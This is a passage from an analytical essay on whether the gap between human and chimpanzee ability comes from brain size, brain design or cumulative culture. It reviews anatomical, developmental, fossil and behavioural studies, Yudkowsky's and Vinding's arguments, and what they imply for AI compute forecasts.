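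A chimpanzee brain enlarged in the way primate brains normally scale would show the same changes, so they are effects of size. Only a departure from that pattern can be evidence of redesign.

### The dispute over the frontal cortex

The most popular candidate for such a departure is the frontal cortex, especially the prefrontal cortex, which lies in front of the areas that control movement and contributes to planning and decision-making. In the early twentieth century, the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann estimated that the prefrontal region took up 29% of the surface of the human cortex but only 17% of the chimpanzee's. *The prefrontal cortex* still cites these figures.

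Semendeferi, Lu and colleagues (2002) challenged this picture in *Humans and great apes share a large frontal cortex*. According to Scientific American's *Brain Study Casts Doubt on Theory of How Human Intelligence Evolved*, they scanned 15 great apes, four lesser apes, five monkeys and ten humans, all living. They found that the human frontal cortex was about as large as expected for a primate brain of human size. Barton and Venditti (2013), in *Human frontal lobes are not relatively large*, reached the same conclusion from five data sets. They also found that the relative size of the frontal cortex had changed at an unremarkable rate on the human branch of the family tree, and faster on some other branches.

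However, Semendeferi's team measured the whole frontal cortex, including the areas that control movement. If those areas grew slowly while the prefrontal part grew quickly, the size of the whole frontal cortex could look ordinary.

Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates*, measured the parts separately in scans of 60 humans, 29 chimpanzees and 19 macaque monkeys. They drew the prefrontal boundary in more than one way, including one based on the layering of cells in the cortex and another that cuts straight across at the genu, the front bend of the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain. In the table, grey matter is the tissue that contains the neurons' cell bodies, and percentages are shares of all grey or all white matter.

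| Tissue | Human | Chimpanzee | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cortical grey matter | 512 cm³ | 134 cm³ | 3.8 |
| Prefrontal grey matter, by cell layers | 105 cm³ (21%) | 23.2 cm³ (17%) | 4.5 |
| Prefrontal grey matter, by the genu | 77.2 cm³ (15%) | 18.5 cm³ (14%) | 4.2 |
| Primary visual cortex | 14.0 cm³ (2.7%) | 7.5 cm³ (5.6%) | 1.9 |
| Primary motor cortex | 11.2 cm³ (2.2%) | 8.1 cm³ (6.0%) | 1.4 |
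| All white matter | 443 cm³ | 119 cm³ | 3.7 |
| Prefrontal white matter, by the genu | 52.3 cm³ (12%) | 8.5 cm³ (7%) | 6.2 |

The genu is easy to find in any brain, but a boundary there leaves out prefrontal tissue further back, and more of it in humans than in other species. The prefrontal share of grey matter is barely larger in humans than in chimpanzees with that boundary, but about 1.2 times as large with the boundary based on cell layers.

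The choice of boundary also affects neuron counts. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) reports that the prefrontal region holds about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. But that study used the genu as its boundary, and Donahue and colleagues point out that it counted neurons in only one brain per species.

Most of the enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex is proportional to the growth of cortical grey matter as a whole, even when the prefrontal boundary is drawn in a way that favours a human difference. If the chimpanzee's prefrontal cortex were enlarged by the same factor as its total cortical grey matter, it would measure 89 cm³. The human figure is 105 cm³, so proportional growth accounts for about 80% of the increase.

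The remaining 20% may not be a departure either, because the prefrontal share tends to rise in larger primate brains. It is 13% in macaques, whose cortex has 34.4 cm³ of grey matter. A power law drawn through the macaque and chimpanzee figures predicts about 119 cm³ of prefrontal grey matter in a human-sized cortex, slightly more than humans have. The same method predicts about 41 cm³ of prefrontal white matter, but humans have 52 cm³. Two species are very weak evidence of a trend, and Donahue's team warned that even three were too few to say whether humans are exceptional. Still, both sides could be partly right, because the human prefrontal share can be larger than the chimpanzee share but no larger than human brain size predicts.

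*Exceptional Evolutionary Expansion of Prefrontal Cortex in Great Apes and Humans* (2017) finds that the prefrontal cortex grew beyond the primate trend, but that this growth began 15 to 19 million years ago in the common ancestor of the great apes, so chimpanzees would have inherited it too.

Smaller regions differ more. *Investigating the role of the left inferior frontal gyrus in language evolution* cites measurements of areas 44 and 45, two neighbouring frontal areas associated with language. On the left side of the brain, they are 6.6 and 6.0 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. Areas well outside the frontal lobe have also grown. *Genetic mapping and evolutionary analysis of human-expanded cognitive networks* reports that part of the right parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, is 3.7 times as large in humans, compared with 4.0 times for the most enlarged frontal area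 in its data.

### Long-range connections

Two brains with regions of the same relative size could still be wired very differently. In *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas*, Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues (2025) compared wiring across the whole cortex in 30 humans, 23 chimpanzees and eight macaques. For each point on the cortex, they estimated how strongly it connects to each of 18 large fibre bundles that all three species have. For each human point, they then found the chimpanzee point with the most similar 18 values and measured how much the two still differed.

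The largest differences were mostly in the temporal and parietal lobes, at the side and towards the back of the brain, although one part of the frontal lobe also differed greatly. Much of the difference came from the arcuate fascicle, a bundle of nerve fibres that curves between the frontal and temporal lobes. In humans it connects strongly to the middle of the temporal lobe, but the best-matching points in chimpanzees and macaques lacked this connection. In the lower frontal lobe, chimpanzees had some of the human pattern and macaques had none, which suggests that the bundle's frontal extension began in apes and its temporal extension came later, in the human line.

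The researchers also used a database of human brain-imaging experiments to look up which tasks activate the regions that differ most, and language and social tasks stood out. This shows what the regions do in people today, but not how much their wiring contributed to the gap in ability.

This is the best evidence here for a change of design, though it has limits. The scans trace fibres indirectly, through the movement of water in the tissue, and the chimpanzee scans were coarser than the human ones. The comparison covers only bundles that all three species share, so it can't detect a new one. We also don't know whether an ape brain grown to human size would have kept the chimpanzee pattern, because no other ape has a brain that large.

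### Cells and the pace of development

The two species look more alike at the level of cells. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that the human cortex has the same layers as the cortex of other great apes, with similar proportions of cell types in them. It puts the difference at about eight billion neurons, or almost three million extra neurons an hour over the roughly 112 days in which a fetus produces them. A slightly longer period of cell division could explain most of this increase, because the total would double if the cells that produce neurons each divided in two once more before starting.

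Semendeferi et al. (2011), in *Spatial organization of neurons*, compared several brain areas in humans and apes and found that neurons at the very front of the brain have more room between them for connections in humans than in apes. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that human prefrontal neurons also have more spines, where many synapses form, than those of other primates. If each prefrontal neuron has more synapses, the ratio of neuron counts understates the difference in running compute.

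Human neurons may also have different electrical properties. In 2021 Lou Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues recorded from large cortical neurons in humans and nine other mammal species. The flow of charge through the cells' membranes followed a common trend with cell size in the nine other species, but fell below that trend in humans. The lower flow might save energy. The team did not test chimpanzees, so the change could be older than the split between chimpanzees and humans, and nobody has shown that it improves thinking.

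The clearest differences are in timing. *ALS/FTD*, a paper on neurodegenerative disease, notes that both species' brains reach adult size by about age three or four, but that the human frontal lobe keeps developing until at least the early twenties. Xiling Liu and colleagues found in 2012 that genes involved in building synapses in the prefrontal cortex are most active before age one in chimpanzees and at around five in humans. Daniel Miller and colleagues reported the same year that the insulation of cortical fibres finishes at about sexual maturity in chimpanzees but continues into adulthood in humans.

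Slower maturation counts as design under the definition used here, but its main benefit may be more time to learn, which amounts to more training compute. It could therefore be classed as either size or design, and some of the disagreement about size and design is over how to classify it.

### Extinct relatives as tests

Fossil species had combinations of brain size and design that no living species has. Their skulls preserve the brain's volume and some of its surface shape, but nothing of its internal wiring, and even the surface is hard to interpret. Bruner (2017) argues in *Language, Paleoneurology, and the Fronto-Parietal System* that fossils have so far provided no evidence of frontal-lobe evolution, and that the pattern of frontal folds has been similar in all human species for at least two million years.

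| Species | Brain volume | Archaeological claim | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo floresiensis* | About 420 cm³, from one skull | Made stone tools | Widely accepted |
| *Homo naledi* | About 465 to 610 cm³ | Buried its dead | Disputed |
| Neanderthals | About 1,500 cm³ | Buried their dead | Widely accepted for some sites |
| Neanderthals | About 1,500 cm³ | Painted caves in Spain | Disputed, because of the dating |

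*Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores, where its bones date from about 100,000 to 60,000 years ago. It stood just over a metre tall. Archaeologists found simple stone flakes in the same cave as the bones, in layers older than any sign of modern humans there. The evidence of fire in the cave, which early reports attributed to *H. floresiensis*, now appears to come from modern humans who arrived later. Researchers have not settled whether the species hunted the island's dwarf elephants or scavenged them.

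Wild chimpanzees crack nuts with stones but are not known to strike flakes deliberately for use as cutting tools. Kanzi, a captive bonobo, learned to do it after people showed him how. *Homo floresiensis*, whose brain was not much larger than a chimpanzee's, seems to have kept up this skill that wild chimpanzees lack, which is evidence that size is not all that matters. The skill is modest, however, and no one has found art or complex tools that can be securely linked to the species. If its ancestors had larger brains, as one leading theory holds, the species may show that a good design partly survives shrinkage, but not how such a design first arose.

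*Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa roughly 335,000 to 240,000 years ago. In 2023 Lee Berger and colleagues argued that it had carried its dead deep into the Rising Star cave system and buried them in pits. Most of the expert reviewers found the evidence inadequate, and other archaeologists argued that natural processes could have covered the bones. Berger's team published a longer defence in 2025. If the burials are real, a brain less than half the size of ours supported planned, cooperative behaviour that no living ape shows. But the burials are still disputed, so this species is only weak evidence for now.

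Neanderthals show that a brain of our size did not guarantee the later achievements of our species. *The Human Frontal Lobes and Frontal Network Systems* gives their average brain volume as about 1,500 mL, compared with 1,350 mL for modern humans and 450 mL for *Australopithecus africanus*, an earlier relative. Neanderthals controlled fire, hunted large animals and glued stone points to wooden shafts, but they did not build cities or invent writing. Neither did modern humans for most of the time that both species existed, so their lack of cities and writing doesn't show that an individual Neanderthal was less intelligent than a human of the time.

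### Yudkowsky's argument from time

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky offers two arguments that bear on the balance between size and algorithms. The simpler one concerns the time that human evolution took:

1. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly when a different size is strongly advantageous.
2. If a fourfold enlargement of an australopithecine brain had been enough to produce a human, selection would have favoured the enlargement.
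3. The change should then have taken much less time than it did.
4. Something slower must have set the pace, most likely improvements in the brain's algorithms.

The first step is sound. If average brain size rose by 0.1% per generation, it would quadruple in about 1,400 generations, or 35,000 years at 25 years each. That increase is tiny compared with the 10% or so by which people's brains typically differ from the average. Yet brains took roughly two million years to reach their present size.

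The second step is weaker, because a larger brain might have been useful but not worth the extra energy. By the figures given earlier, a human brain uses about 350 kcal a day more than a chimpanzee's. Ancestors who couldn't reliably find that much extra food would not have benefited from a larger brain, however clever it made them. Brains may therefore have grown only once better food was available, such as more meat or cooked plants, without needing better algorithms.

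Birth could have slowed the evolution of larger brains in a similar way, since a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. But human babies are born with only about 30% of their adult brain size, compared with about 40% in chimpanzees. Evolution could therefore enlarge the adult brain partly by moving growth to after birth, though that change also takes time and makes infants more helpless.

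Given these alternatives, we can't conclude from slow growth alone that algorithms were responsible for most of the change, though the algorithms may still have changed.

### Yudkowsky's argument from cost

The other argument starts from the brain's energy use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could instead go to something else, such as the immune system. In a species near evolutionary equilibrium, a little extra energy should add about the same amount to reproductive success wherever the body uses it. If it added more to reproductive success in the immune system, selection would shift energy there.

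Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy. If additional thinking is worth little, selection will shrink the brain, and the saved energy will go elsewhere in the body. But our ancestors' brains grew. Yudkowsky infers that some of the improvements in their algorithms made each additional bit of brain more valuable than before. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, people may buy so much more light that they spend more on lighting than before.

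A simple formula shows what the argument establishes. Let *s* be brain size, and suppose that the benefit of a little more brain is *a*/√*s*, which falls as the brain gets larger, while its cost is always *c*. The brain stops growing when the two are equal, which gives

*s* = (*a*/*c*)²

For *s* to quadruple, *a*/*c* has to double. Better algorithms could double *a*, and so could a change in the animal's circumstances that made thinking more valuable, such as larger groups with more rivals to outwit. Food that was easier to get could halve *c*. Brain growth shows that the ratio rose, but not why. How much it rose also depends on the curve. If the benefit fell with the fourth root of *s* instead of the square root, a 41% rise in *a*/*c* would quadruple *s*.

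Selection for traits other than intelligence weakens the inference further. If larger brains spread partly because they helped to attract mates or control movement, the value of extra brain tissue would have risen without any improvement in reasoning.

Yudkowsky recognised much of this. He distinguished how brain size affects thinking from how thinking affects reproduction, and noted that John von Neumann, reputedly one of the cleverest people who ever lived, had only one child.

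He also considered why human brains stopped getting larger. Difficult births could explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size, even if such a head would produce superintelligence. But some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived the birth, and Neanderthal brains may have been larger than ours. He concluded that recent evolution has probably not selected strongly for larger brains.

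Food would also limit a further tripling of brain size. The brain's energy use would rise from about 516 to 1,550 kcal a day, so a person who now needs 2,600 kcal would need about 3,600. AI developers have to pay for electricity and cooling, but childbirth and the supply of foraged food don't limit the size of a data centre. The size at which human brains stopped growing is therefore a poor guide to how much compute would be useful.

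### The case for size and longer learning

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argues that the human brain is just a scaled-up primate brain and that language made the decisive difference. In his view, evolution adjusted only a few general settings, mainly brain size and the length of childhood. He compares this to OpenAI's GPT series of language models, in which larger versions of a similar design produced much better results.

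The cellular evidence fits this view well. Humans have about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of their size, arranged in the same layers as in other apes. The frontal cortex is not clearly out of proportion, though it was the favourite example of human redesign for a century. The wiring evidence fits less well, especially the extended arcuate fascicle. Cannell could reply that the extension is a modest change that matters mainly because it helps with language.

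His position doesn't imply that brains larger than ours would be much cleverer. He notes that whales and elephants face few limits on head size, yet their neuron and synapse counts levelled off within about a factor of ten of ours. He also applies Chinchilla scaling, the rule for balancing a language model's size against its training data, and concludes that the human brain is already too large for the amount of experience in a lifetime.

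A critic in the same online discussion objected that a rule fitted to language models may not apply to brains. Using it requires converting neurons into model parameters and years of experience into training data, and the critic doubted that anyone could do either to within a factor of ten. The rule also describes the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute. A brain that is too large by this standard would gain more from extra data than from extra neurons, but extra neurons could still help. These objections seem right, and they leave open how much a larger brain would learn from one human lifetime.

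### What a joint change means for compute

If size and design changed together, there may be no correct answer to how much of the gap each caused. As an invented example, suppose a chimpanzee scores 1 on some scale of ability. Tripling the size of its brain raises the score to 2, improving the design also raises it to 2, and doing both raises it to 10. The larger brain then adds one point if it comes first and eight if it comes after the better design.

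Expressing the design change as effective compute is more useful for forecasts. The earlier estimate put a human's lifetime training compute at three to six times a chimpanzee's. If a better design makes each calculation worth *d* calculations under the old design, a human's effective compute is 3*d* to 6*d* times a chimpanzee's.

| Gain from better design (*d*) | Total increase in effective compute |
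|---|---|
| None (1) | 3 to 6 times |
| 3 | 9 to 18 times |
| 10 | 30 to 60 times |
| 100 | 300 to 600 times |

Nobody has measured *d*, and the anatomical evidence can't supply it. A count of fibres or spines doesn't show how many calculations they save.

If an AI project's chimpanzee-level system already has a design as good as the human brain's, three to six times the training compute might be enough to reach human level. If the system has the equivalent of an ape's design and *d* is 10, the developers could look for the better design, which would take an unknown amount of work, or try to make up for it with 30 to 60 times the compute. More compute may not be able to substitute for some designs.

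If Yudkowsky's argument from cost is correct, the return on compute is not fixed. Better algorithms can make additional hardware more valuable, and more hardware can make the next algorithmic improvement more valuable. He therefore saw little point in predicting human-level AI from growth in computing power alone, since the amount of hardware needed changes whenever the algorithms do.

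## Whether the gap lies in individual minds or in culture

Comparing brains leaves out the knowledge that humans learn from earlier generations. In 1861 the explorers Robert O'Hara Burke and William John Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had long fed themselves. They ate nardoo, a local fern, without preparing it as the Yandruwandha did. Both men wasted away and died, probably in part because badly prepared nardoo destroys vitamin B1. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses this case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) to argue that people survive mainly by using what others have taught them.

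The gap between one human and one chimpanzee depends heavily on whether we compare them untaught or after each has learned what its group knows.

One participant in the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* claims that a child without human culture behaves no more intelligently than a chimpanzee. Nobody can ethically test this by raising a child without teaching. The known cases of children who grew up without human culture are poor evidence for the claim, since most of them suffered severe neglect and some may already have had disabilities.

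Deaf children in Nicaragua provide better evidence, and it points the other way. From the late 1970s, schools in Managua brought together deaf children who had no shared sign language, and the children created one. Younger children who joined later made its grammar more regular. The first children had learned some things from their families, but nobody had given them a language. Chimpanzees living together have never produced anything similar.

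### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school.

The researchers compared two explanations of human ability. If a larger brain makes humans better at thinking in general, the children should outperform the apes on every kind of task. The cultural intelligence hypothesis holds that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with other people, and acquire most of their other abilities through those skills. If that is right, young children should outperform apes on social tasks but do about as well as them on physical ones.

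Each participant did 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. The table gives the average share of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a reward that changes place | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using noise to find a hidden reward | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
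| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |

The averages fit the cultural intelligence hypothesis very well, but they depend heavily on a few tasks. Copying had only three trials, yet it accounts for about two-thirds of the children's lead over chimpanzees in the social average. The stick task had only one trial, and without it the children would lead on physical tasks by about 73% to 67%.

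Guessing also makes differences look smaller, and subjects could guess on far more of the physical tasks than the social ones. Suppose one animal knows where the food is 50% of the time, another knows 30% of the time, and both otherwise guess between two cups. They will score 75% and 65%, so a 20-point difference in knowledge becomes a 10-point difference in scores.

Herrmann and colleagues recognised that the children did better on the causal tasks that didn't involve handling a tool. They allowed that the distinctively human skill might be understanding hidden causes of any kind, with other people's intentions as a special case.

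The tie between children and apes on physical tasks also doesn't last. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber, 2014) compared 48 children with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages, from two to four. At two, the children and apes did about equally well on physical tasks. By four, the children were ahead, while the apes were still at the two-year-old level. On social tasks, the children were already ahead at two, and their lead had grown by four.

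Each explanation can account for this. The children may have used their social skills to learn about the physical world, or their slowly maturing brains may have begun to show a general advantage. The 2007 study compared children aged two and a half with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average, so the tie between them is weak evidence that the two species have equal general ability.

### Were the tests fair to apes?

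The primatologist Frans de Waal pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps* that the children, unlike the apes, had experimenters of their own species. Herrmann and colleagues replied that earlier studies with the same social tasks had found no evidence that the experimenter's species mattered. They had also measured how readily participants approached new people and objects. The apes were bolder than the children, and boldness didn't predict social scores in any species. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the apes were nervous, but even a confident ape may find human gestures hard to read.

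Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, criticized the comparison more broadly because the children had spent their lives among people who point at things and hand them over, whereas most captive apes have much less experience of this. The apes also sat behind barriers, although in Herrmann's study the children and some of the apes had the same kind of window.

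Upbringing seems to matter. In an earlier study of pointing, children did better than apes on average, but when Leavens compared the children with only the two apes that had grown up in human surroundings, the two groups did about equally well. Two apes are a very small sample, but Russell, Lyn and Schaeffer (2011), in *The Role of Socio-Communicative Rearing Environments*, also objected that the 2007 comparison had not controlled for rearing.

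If these critics are right, some of the social gap comes from experience rather than evolved differences between the species. That would weaken the claim that humans have specialised social skills from birth, but strengthen the more general claim that individuals' abilities depend on who raises them.

The battery also covers only fairly basic skills. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens do about as well as great apes on such tests. Two species with equal scores may still differ in how much they could learn with further teaching.

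### Memory for numbers

People who think culture explains the gap sometimes add that chimpanzees have better working memory (the ability to hold information in mind for a short time) than humans. Vinding makes this claim in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*.

In a 2007 experiment by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa, five numerals appeared briefly on a touchscreen before white squares covered them, and the participant had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 80% of trials right even when the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds. University students did about as well as Ayumu at 650 milliseconds but fell to about 40% at 210.

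Ayumu had practised far more than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported in 2009 that people who practised the task could match him, and Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson found in 2010 that two trained students could do better. The experiment therefore shows that at least one chimpanzee can come close to trained humans on a task that needs quick visual memory, but it doesn't establish that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans. We can also infer little from it about the ability to hold a long argument or a set of instructions in mind.

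### Building on earlier solutions

Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that each generation inherits and improves on. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2011), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, looked for its beginnings with a puzzle box that had three stages:

1. Sliding a door released a poor reward.
2. Pressing a button allowed the door to slide further and released a better reward.
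3. Turning a dial allowed the door to slide further still and released the best reward.

Chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys received carrot, apple and then grapes for successive stages, while children received increasingly attractive stickers. The 35 children, aged three or four, worked in eight groups, and 15 of them had reached stage three after two and a half hours. Four groups of chimpanzees had 30 hours each, but only one of the 33 animals reached stage three and four more reached stage two. Trained demonstrators did not help other chimpanzee groups much. No capuchin reached stage three in 53 hours.

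The researchers saw children teach each other 23 times, always using words, and give away stickers 215 times. They never saw an ape or monkey voluntarily give away food. All 15 children who reached stage three had received teaching or gifts, or had usually copied other children. Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity made cumulative learning possible.

In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) tested whether children could solve the box alone. They gave it to 35 children of about the same age, one at a time, for 20 minutes each, and some reached the final stage without help. Two of the original researchers took part in this study, which makes the correction more persuasive.

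A child working alone for 20 minutes could do something that almost no chimpanzee managed in 30 hours in a group, so the experiment is partly evidence that the gap lies in individual minds. But children in Britain meet buttons, dials and sliding doors from an early age, so even a child tested alone brings some cultural experience to the task.

Reindl and colleagues distinguish two meanings of cumulative culture. Some researchers require only that a technique improves as animals pass it on, while others also require that it eventually becomes too difficult for one individual to invent. Homing pigeons meet the weaker standard because successive birds can improve a flight route. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduces this in simulated navigators without sophisticated thought or communication, so this kind of accumulation needs very little intelligence.

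Until recently, the evidence for cumulative culture in apes was slight. *Human cumulative culture* (Dean, Vale and colleagues, 2015) described only human culture as unambiguously cumulative. Victoria Horner, who studies chimpanzees, told Discover in *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t* that cumulative culture must be extremely rare in other species if it exists, but that the puzzle-box data didn't show it was totally absent in chimpanzees.

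Two studies from 2024 support her caution. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a device that released peanuts if an animal fetched a ball, held a drawer open and put the ball inside. None of them worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill. Chimpanzees can therefore learn from each other a skill they fail to invent, although here humans invented it.

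Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared the behaviour of wild chimpanzee populations with genetic evidence of past migration. Populations that used complex sets of tools tended to have been in contact, as one would expect if migrating females had spread the techniques. This is the better evidence that chimpanzees accumulate knowledge by themselves, but it is a correlation, and nobody observed chimpanzees improving the tools. Chimpanzees seem to have a little cumulative culture, so they differ from humans in degree, though the difference is still very large.

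### The cultural explanation

On the cultural account, our ancestors became somewhat better at learning from each other, and language later allowed them to pass on much more. Once people discovered more than they forgot, their knowledge could grow for thousands of years without further changes in their brains. The gain from crossing this threshold comes only once.

Experiments with people fit the account. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reports that techniques improve more reliably when participants can use teaching or language, and when groups are larger or partially connected. People don't need to understand why an improvement works. In one experiment, successive participants made a wheel run faster without learning the physics behind it.

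Populations can also lose knowledge without any change in their brains. Participants in the online discussion cite Henrich's examples of isolated populations that lost complex technology, such as boats, after becoming too small to sustain it. They also note that chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, yet leopards sometimes kill them. Being cleverer than another species doesn't bring anything like human dominance unless it leads to something like better weapons.

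Vinding uses the cultural account to argue against the overshoot claim. He describes symbolic language and cumulative technology as "zero-to-one" differences. A species that already predicts the motions of the planets can only improve its predictions, because it has already taken the step from having no physics to having some. He also stresses that much of the gap opened between early and modern humans, after most of the biological change had already happened.

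He supports this with Robin Hanson's reply to the claim that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson argues that goldfish seem unable to understand anything abstractly, while humans can reason about many kinds of mind, including minds more capable than our own.

I find Vinding's argument stronger about understanding than about power. 

A farming village and an industrial state both have language and technology, but the state can do far more. An AI could have a similar lead over humans without gaining any ability that humans lack entirely.

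Vinding's other example is chess. Under the Elo system, which rates players by their results, a beginner is rated about 300 and the best human rating ever is 2882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would rate about 3600, so the best human is much closer to perfection than to a beginner. But a player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect less than 2% of the available game points, which means losing nearly every game. Most real problems also have no known limit like the one in chess.

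### A toy model

A simple model shows how a small change in individuals could produce a large gap between species. All its numbers are invented.

Let *c* be individual capacity, with the chimpanzee at 1, and let *K* be the knowledge that a group retains. An individual's ability is *c* × *K*. Each generation discovers *c* units of knowledge for itself and passes on *R* units for every unit it inherited, after forgetting some things and improving others. The next generation's knowledge is therefore

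*K*(next) = *c* + *R* × *K*

Better learners forget less and improve more, so let *R* = 0.9*c*. Learning also takes time, so suppose nobody can learn more than 10,000*c* units in a lifetime, which caps *K*.

At chimpanzee capacity, *R* is 0.9, and each generation loses a tenth of what it inherits. Knowledge stops growing when new discoveries only replace the losses. This happens when *K* = 1 + 0.9*K*, so *K* is 10.

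If capacity rises by 20%, *R* becomes 1.08, so each generation passes on 8% more than it inherited. Knowledge reaches its ceiling of 12,000 units after about 80 generations, or 2,000 years at 25 years per generation. The table also shows two further increases of 20%. An untaught individual has only their own *c* units of knowledge.

| Capacity | *R* | Retained knowledge | Ability, taught | Ability, untaught |
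|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.08 | 12,000 | 14,400 | 1.4 |
| 1.44 | 1.30 | 14,400 | 20,700 | 2.1 |
| 1.73 | 1.56 | 17,300 | 29,900 | 3.0 |

The first increase in capacity raises *R* above 1 and multiplies a taught individual's ability by 1,440. Each later increase multiplies it by only 1.44, because *R* is already above 1. Every increase multiplies an untaught individual's ability by 1.44, so someone who tested only untaught individuals would never notice the threshold.

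The jump could also have happened without an increase in capacity. If language or a larger population had raised *R* to 1.08 while *c* stayed at 1, ability would still have risen from 10 to 10,000.

More detailed models behave similarly. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, emphasise the importance of accurate copying. The simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* also have a threshold. When social learning is already widespread, it persists and large brains evolve under many conditions once copying is more than 85% accurate. When most individuals start by learning alone, copying must be nearly 100% accurate, although the paper cautions that its assumptions may exaggerate this requirement.

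The later gains in the toy model are small because of the ceiling. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* gives a reason to expect some limit, since people must learn existing knowledge before they can add to it. But specialists can divide the learning between them, and humanity may be far below any limit. Without a ceiling, the second increase in capacity would raise growth from 8% to about 30% per generation, so knowledge would grow about 13-fold over ten generations instead of about twofold. The threshold would still be crossed only once, but further increases in capacity would continue to speed up growth.

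### The case for greater information capacity

Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024) that human minds can take in, hold and process more information of every kind. They think this general increase, rather than a special social or linguistic skill, made language, mathematics and complex social learning possible.

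More of the same ability can produce what looks like a new kind of ability. A cook's apprentice who can keep only three steps in mind can't copy a seven-step recipe, however closely they watch. With a little more memory, they can learn that recipe and many others.

Their account fits earlier experiments in which they and their colleagues trained people and macaque monkeys to arrange symbols in nested sequences, like one pair of brackets inside another. Many researchers had thought that only humans could produce such sequences. The monkeys learned to do it but needed more training than children. But the extra training might also mean that the monkeys solved the problem differently.

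The ape-child results are mixed evidence for this account. The children's growing lead on physical tasks between ages two and four fits a general advantage. But the largest difference in the 2007 study was in copying simple solutions. When an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube, the children copied the method, while the apes tried to bite and break the tube. Remembering how to open a tube doesn't seem to take much capacity, so the children's greater tendency to follow a demonstration probably mattered more.

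If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, premise 4 becomes more plausible, because a larger brain could have caused much of the gap by increasing general capacity. The comparison would be better evidence that adding compute helps AI. It still wouldn't show how much added compute helps, because greater capacity could have had most of its effect by taking our ancestors past the cultural threshold.

### Yudkowsky's replies

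Yudkowsky has argued against the cultural account that culture helps only minds able to use it. Attempts to raise chimpanzees in human homes support his argument. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son. Gua adapted well to the household but never learned to speak. Keith and Catherine Hayes raised another chimpanzee, Viki, in the 1940s and 1950s, and she learned to say about four words.

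Chimpanzees have poor control of their voices, so speech is an unfair test of their language ability. Kanzi, the bonobo who learned to make stone flakes, responded correctly to about 70% of several hundred spoken requests, slightly better than a two-year-old girl who took the same test. But Kanzi did not go on to learn far more language, as the girl did, so access to human culture evidently isn't enough to close the gap.

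Supporters of the cultural account can agree with this, since they too think that humans evolved to be better learners. The remaining disagreement is over whether humans mainly got better at learning from others or at thinking generally. The two may be hard to separate. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, found that Sumatran orangutans in zoos solved problems better than Bornean ones, which are less sociable in the wild. They suggest that selection for social learning also improves individual learning.

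Yudkowsky's other reply is that humans may be barely past the threshold. Technology can accumulate much faster than brains evolve, so the first species able to build computers will probably build them before it becomes much cleverer. In the toy model, knowledge takes only 2,000 years to reach its ceiling, which is very little time for evolution.

It is plausible that we are barely past the threshold for science, which is only a few centuries old in its modern form. This is less plausible for cumulative culture as a whole, because our ancestors were making stone tools more than two million years ago and their brains grew a great deal afterwards. Even if we are barely past the threshold, we can infer only that more capable minds are possible, not how much more they could do or how much compute they would need.

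To settle the dispute, we would need to see what a mind with much greater capacity than ours could do with the same culture, and what something like a chimpanzee could do if it had a human ability to learn from others but was otherwise unchanged. Nobody has observed either, so Vinding and Yudkowsky can both accept every experiment described here and still disagree about what lies beyond human ability.

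### Systems trained on human text

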